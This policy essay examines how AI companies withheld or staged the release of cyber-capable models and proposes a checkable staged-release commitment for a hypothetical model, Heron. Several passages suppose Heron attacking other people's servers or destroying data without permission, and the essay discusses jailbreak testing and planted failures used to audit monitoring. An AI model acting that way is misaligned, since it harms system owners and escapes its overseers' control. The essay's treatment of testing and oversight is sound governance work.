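A rule that binds only one company can hurt that company without removing the danger. In June 2026, while export controls kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and expanded its partnerships abroad. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the OpenAI model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's model was also limited to vetted users, but the government treated the two very similar products differently. Neither the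 White House nor OpenAI explained why.

A reward for waiting works like a fine for releasing. If careful companies attract enough extra customers and staff, waiting can be the better choice even without a law. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, though, the reward would have to be worth more than 3 to make waiting the better choice while the rival releases. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind.

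Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without an industry-wide rule, and its business kept growing. According to Silicon Continent, it told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion for April to June, a quarter that included all nine weeks of the restriction. Anthropic was still selling its other models, and nobody can know how much more it would have earned by selling this one to everyone. A company with other good products could evidently bear the cost of waiting, but a startup with a single model might not survive it.

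The safety gain was smaller than Anthropic might have hoped. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model. Still, attackers had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards to use its full ability. The two-by-two table leaves out this middle option, in which a model is released with strong filters.

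A company that waits can't count on its rivals choosing not to build the dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Improving a model's programming may therefore improve its hacking too, even if the company didn't intend it.

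Companies could agree to wait. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work, and nobody would resume until they met certain safety thresholds. The scheme covers research and development as well as release, so it would restrict a company much more than a delayed launch does. Its weakness is that it relies on trust, since a company could gain a lead by secretly working while the others paused.

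Amodei would rather have a law, and in June he called for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking models until their safeguards are good enough over limiting the computing power for AI research, because blocking gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under that policy, the 8 in the example would go to whichever company finished its safeguards first.

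A company in the lead can gain from rules that hold every developer in its current place. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make such rules wrong, but it is a good reason to have a government set the standard and an independent body test against it.

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer, so it could delay the danger only until a company it did not cover published a similar model. If there were no repairs to make or safeguards to improve during the delay, American users would wait and gain little.

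### Restriction as marketing

In April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos "fear-based marketing". On April 30 he announced that OpenAI would give GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*, 2026). A source told Axios that the new model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

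The two companies were restricting different things, although the timing was awkward. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public and was holding back a version with looser safeguards, while Anthropic had withheld its model altogether. So Altman could consistently object to how Anthropic described the danger, or to how much it withheld, and still agree that some uses should be limited to vetted users. But the danger became much harder to dismiss as just a sales pitch once OpenAI had a comparable model and restricted a version of it too.

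In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's case with that of GPT-2, whose developer was also accused of hype. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what a machine that wrote text on demand might do. Anthropic warned specifically that anyone with a credit card could get ways to break into almost any software. That claim is specific enough for others to test. Mozilla's bug fixes and the British institute's simulated attacks supported much of it, but attackers have exploited few published flaws, so the scale of the danger is still debatable.

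Outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule it published in advance, but not what its motives were. They had no such rule to check for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to keep the model from the public.

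## Whether staged release can be defined

Outsiders could check a company's promise to stage its releases only if they knew what the promise required. In *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that people regularly recommend the practice to AI companies without making clear what it requires. Stein-Perlman had seen only one analysis of the practice, a dissertation by Toby Shevlane, and thought the term had become vaguer since GPT-2.

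For GPT-2, staged release meant publishing weaker versions of the model before the full one and using the time in between to notice problems. Developers now offer many of their best models only through an API, and Stein-Perlman wrote that staged release "has no precise definition" for these models. It roughly means starting with a narrow release and using it to find and fix problems. Stein-Perlman wrote that this could involve releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or limiting access or applications at launch, for example by switching off fine-tuning and plugins.

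Suppose the makers of Heron, the hypothetical coding model, promise a staged release, then open the full model to everyone but withhold fine-tuning for a week. They have kept their promise under the last of those three readings. But a hospital that expected trusted partners to get Heron first, and planned to fix its systems before everyone else got access, has no head start.

### Definitions in use

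OpenAI explained its use of the term in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Staggering the release of GPT-2's versions gave the company time to analyse risks and to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". It also hoped people would use the time to become a little more sceptical of what they read. A delay could serve this second purpose even if OpenAI learned nothing during that time.

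Irene Solaiman, that report's first author, later defined the term differently. In the 2023 paper on the gradient of release, Solaiman wrote that staged release happens "over a predetermined amount of time". Developers are meant to use the time between stages to monitor misuse and study possible harms, but the next stage doesn't depend on what they find. Solaiman noted that no standard time frame exists and that serious research on social effects can take weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2 fits this definition poorly, because OpenAI had no schedule when it released the first version.

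Other definitions are about users. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) advised the US government on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Their summary gives staged release as an example of a deployment strategy without explaining it. A later passage describes it as testing a model with "relatively small and trusted groups of users" before making it more widely available. They wanted the government to make good deployment practices a condition of its contracts, but they didn't specify how long the test should last or what would count as passing.

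In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts whether leading AI companies should deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few users and applications and expanding "as confidence in the model's safety increases". Forty-seven agreed. But only 21 of 37 agreed that companies should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing one, and no other statement drew a higher share of disagreement. A flat ban on such models differs from releasing weaker versions first, but both reflect a similar worry about large jumps in capability. Experts who support staging by users may therefore not support staging in its original sense.

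A later survey of 76 experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), used a similar definition but added that a company must release a model in stages through an API before publishing its weights. The researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The experts were therefore judging something much stronger than a company's unsupervised promise.

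One technical developer interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues used "tiered or staged access" to mean increasing openness. The company would first publish research papers and the model's basic design, then offer an API, and finally release the weights. In the first stage, nobody outside the company could use the model.

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, agree to take appropriate safety measures. The Code gives "staging the access to the model" as one example, but signatories can choose other measures instead. To stage access, it suggests limiting API access to vetted users, expanding access gradually based on monitoring after launch, "and/or" not publishing the weights at first. Any one of these is enough, so a company could limit its API to vetted users forever, which is tiered access, and still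 be staging access under the Code.

Other parts of the Code are vague too. It asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the problem of defining staged release by measuring only disclosure. Wan and colleagues ask, "Are the stages of the model's release disclosed?" A company could answer by listing an internal test and a public launch, even if nothing it learned in the test could have affected the launch.

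| Source | What widens | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 report | The strength of the model | OpenAI considers what it learned from weaker versions |
| Solaiman | Access to the system | A set time passes |
| Fist and colleagues | The group of users | Trusted users test the model |
| Schuett and colleagues | Users and applications | Confidence in the model's safety increases |
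| Interviewee in Stinckwich and colleagues | Openness, from papers to weights | People understand the model's safety better |
| EU Code | API access or the weights | Depends on the option; only one mentions monitoring |

None of these definitions specifies how confident the company must be or who decides that it has reached that level of confidence. In June 2026, OpenAI described the launch of GPT-5.6 as a "phased release", while O'Brien (2026) called it "staggered" in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Neither term clarifies the conditions for widening access.

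### Four conditions

A stricter definition could require all of the following:

1. People outside the company get access in at least two steps, and the later step gives more access than the earlier one.
2. The company announces at the first step that it intends to widen access.
3. Its decision to widen access depends on evidence from the first step.
4. Someone can stop the wider release, and would do so if the evidence were bad enough.

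The second condition excludes permanent tiers, as well as launches that a company delayed for some other reason and later called staged releases. OpenAI, for example, began calling GPT-2's release staged only after the first version was out.

The third condition excludes a simple delay, and the fourth excludes reviews that can't change the outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an example of such a review, a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.

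The second and fourth conditions require a company to intend to widen access and also be willing not to. These are compatible if the intention is conditional. If Heron's makers plan a public launch, discover during the trial that Heron attacks other people's servers, and never launch it, they have still carried out a staged release, since the trial was meant to find such problems.

Here is how the conditions apply to four real launches, a rollout limited by computing capacity and an ordinary beta test:

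| Case | Two steps | Announced plan to widen | Depends on evidence | Can stop | Staged release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | From May 2019 | Partly | Partly | Just about |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, among partners | Not to the public | Largely from other models | Yes | No |
| Fable and Mythos pairs | No | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
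| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware | Yes | Yes | No, on capacity | Yes | No |
| Beta test of a photo app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, which is a problem |

### The hard cases

GPT-2 barely qualifies as a staged release, although the term comes from it. It meets the fourth condition only if a delay counts as stopping. OpenAI reasoned in its report that motivated people could replicate the model even if the company never released it, so examples of misuse would affect "the timing of our release decisions". Evidence of misuse might therefore have delayed the full model without stopping its release for good.

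Whether the launch of Mythos Preview was a staged release depends on what counts as the system. The public never got that model, only Fable 5, another of the same class. If the system is Mythos Preview alone, the launch fails the second condition. If it is the whole class of models, the launch looks much more like a staged release, though much of the evidence came from tests on Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 rather than from the first partners. A company should name the system in advance, because if it can choose afterwards, it can make almost any series of launches fit the definition.

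Mythos Preview also shows that a launch can fail the test without being reckless, since keeping a model from the public altogether is more cautious than many staged releases.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, and neither was a step towards the other. The top tier in Toh and Jain's proposal would also fail the test for staged release, because the regulator never has to open it to anyone else. Access within a tier can still be staged, as when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers before giving it to the rest of Daybreak Red.

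GPT-5.6 meets the first two conditions. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners and announced plans to make it generally available "in the coming weeks". McNeal reports that Sam Altman told staff the company hoped to widen access if the limited release went well. But OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement what "well" meant or which result would stop the launch. Government testers were also examining the model during those 13 days, so outsiders can't tell how much the partners' experience mattered.

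The same announcement included a rollout that had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol in July on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, at up to 750 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. It would limit this service to selected customers at first, while it added computing capacity. Customers waiting for access would find it hard to distinguish this from a rollout staged for safety. A slow rollout can reveal a dangerous fault by accident, but OpenAI would expand this one when it had enough hardware, whether or not anyone had looked for faults.

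The four conditions are too loose, because an ordinary beta test can meet them all. Suppose a company gives a new photo-editing app to 1,000 volunteers, announces a public launch for the spring, and will cancel the launch if the app keeps crashing. People recommend staged release to AI companies to limit serious harm, so the third condition should require evidence about such harm.

With that change, the photo app no longer counts as a staged release. Neither does the A/B test of GPT-4o's flattering update, because OpenAI relied on whether users liked the new version. The release of GPT-5.6 still counts, but only because OpenAI was testing whether its safeguards constrained misuse. It was also testing whether legitimate users could "complete normal work reliably and efficiently", which is the purpose of an ordinary beta test.

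### Whether a strict definition would help

A loose term has some advantages. The EU Code applies both to companies that host their models and to companies that publish weights, and no single set of stages would suit both. People who disagree about the details can also use the term to agree that a company shouldn't give a dangerous new model to everyone at once.

The definition of staged release becomes a problem when a promise, a contract or a law depends on it. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote of the framework it examined that "pinning these terms down is what determines whether anything is enforceable". If the government had followed the advice of Fist and colleagues, a contractor could have given its model to ten friendly users for an afternoon and then claimed to have staged the release.

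A strict definition could also encourage token stages. Heron's makers could give the model to three partners for a day, look for disasters in the logs, find none and launch. On paper they would meet all four conditions, and they could claim they would have stopped had they found one. But a loose definition would let them do the same with even less effort. The remedy is to require a minimum amount of evidence, set in a commitment about the particular model, because a trial long enough for a slightly better chatbot might be far too short for Heron.

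Another option is to drop the general term and name its parts. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* does this for types of release. It distinguishes open access from restricted access through an API or hosted service, and gives a question for each type to help developers decide whether their release fits. Companies could describe the order of access just as plainly, with phrases such as "partners first", "fine-tuning later" or "weights last".

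This is the most useful of the three replies. The hospital waiting for Heron would not have misunderstood "fine-tuning later". But these names leave out what has to happen before access widens, so a company would have to state that separately. If it uses one of these names and states the conditions, it doesn't need the term "staged release".

### A commitment that outsiders could check

The makers of Heron could publish the following terms before giving it to anyone outside the company:

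| Subject | Promise |
|---|---|
| Model covered | Heron and any retrained version of it. Retraining restarts the trial. |
| First users | Fifty organisations, chosen by an outside board under published criteria. All of them let an independent auditor read their session logs. |
| Functions | The full model through the API, with the safeguards the public will get. Fine-tuning stays off during the trial. The weights stay private for at least a year after public launch. |
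| Minimum time | 90 days and 4.5 million sessions, whichever takes longer. |
| What the auditor measures | Sessions in which Heron destroys data or attacks a system without permission, the share of planted failures that the company's monitoring catches, and the results of 2,000 hours of outside attacks on the safeguards. |
| What stops the release | One confirmed failure, monitoring that catches less than 95% of planted failures, or one universal jailbreak. The company can fix the problem and try again, up to three trials in total. After a third failed trial, Heron never goes public. |
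| Who decides | The auditor certifies the result. The company can wait longer but cannot overrule the auditor. If the auditor is late, the launch waits. |
| What the company publishes | The number of sessions, failures and jailbreaks in every trial, including failed ones, with the auditor's statement. This appears before the public launch and within 30 business days of each trial. |
| Changes | The company gives 60 days' public notice before changing any of these terms. |

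*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral outside "staged release board" choose who gets early access. The board was meant to cover a wider range of uses than a company might choose by itself, and to reassure auditors who might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

The auditor adds realistic but fake records of failures to the logs and checks whether the company's monitoring flags them. Without this check, a trial could look safe because nobody noticed what went wrong.

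The failure rate that the makers want to rule out determines the number of sessions. If Heron really fails once in a million sessions, monitoring that catches 95% of failures would find an average of about 4.3 failures in a trial of 4.5 million sessions. The chance that a trial finds none is about 1.4%, and the chance that at least one of three trials finds none is about 4%.

The auditor should count repeated runs of the same automated job as one session, which could make the trial much longer than 90 days. The outside attacks on the safeguards partly make up for the lack of attackers among the fifty organisations.

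The 30-day limit on publishing is similar to the EU Code's, under which companies normally can't delay outside evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days. The Code also requires signatories to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Heron's makers would go further by telling the public in advance which results would stop the launch.

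Anyone could check some of these promises. If an ordinary customer could use Heron on day 60, or before the auditor's statement appeared, the company would have broken its word. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor about the number of sessions and failures, so the company shouldn't be able to replace the auditor between trials.

The makers could reasonably use a shorter trial for a minor update. They would have to decide whether an update is minor before the trial, because otherwise they could call any model a minor update once the results looked bad. The commitment covers only people outside the company, so the makers would need separate rules for their own staff's use of Heron.

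The makers could still abandon the commitment after giving 60 days' notice, just as in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. The notice would give customers and regulators time to object, but only a contract or a law could hold the makers to their original terms.
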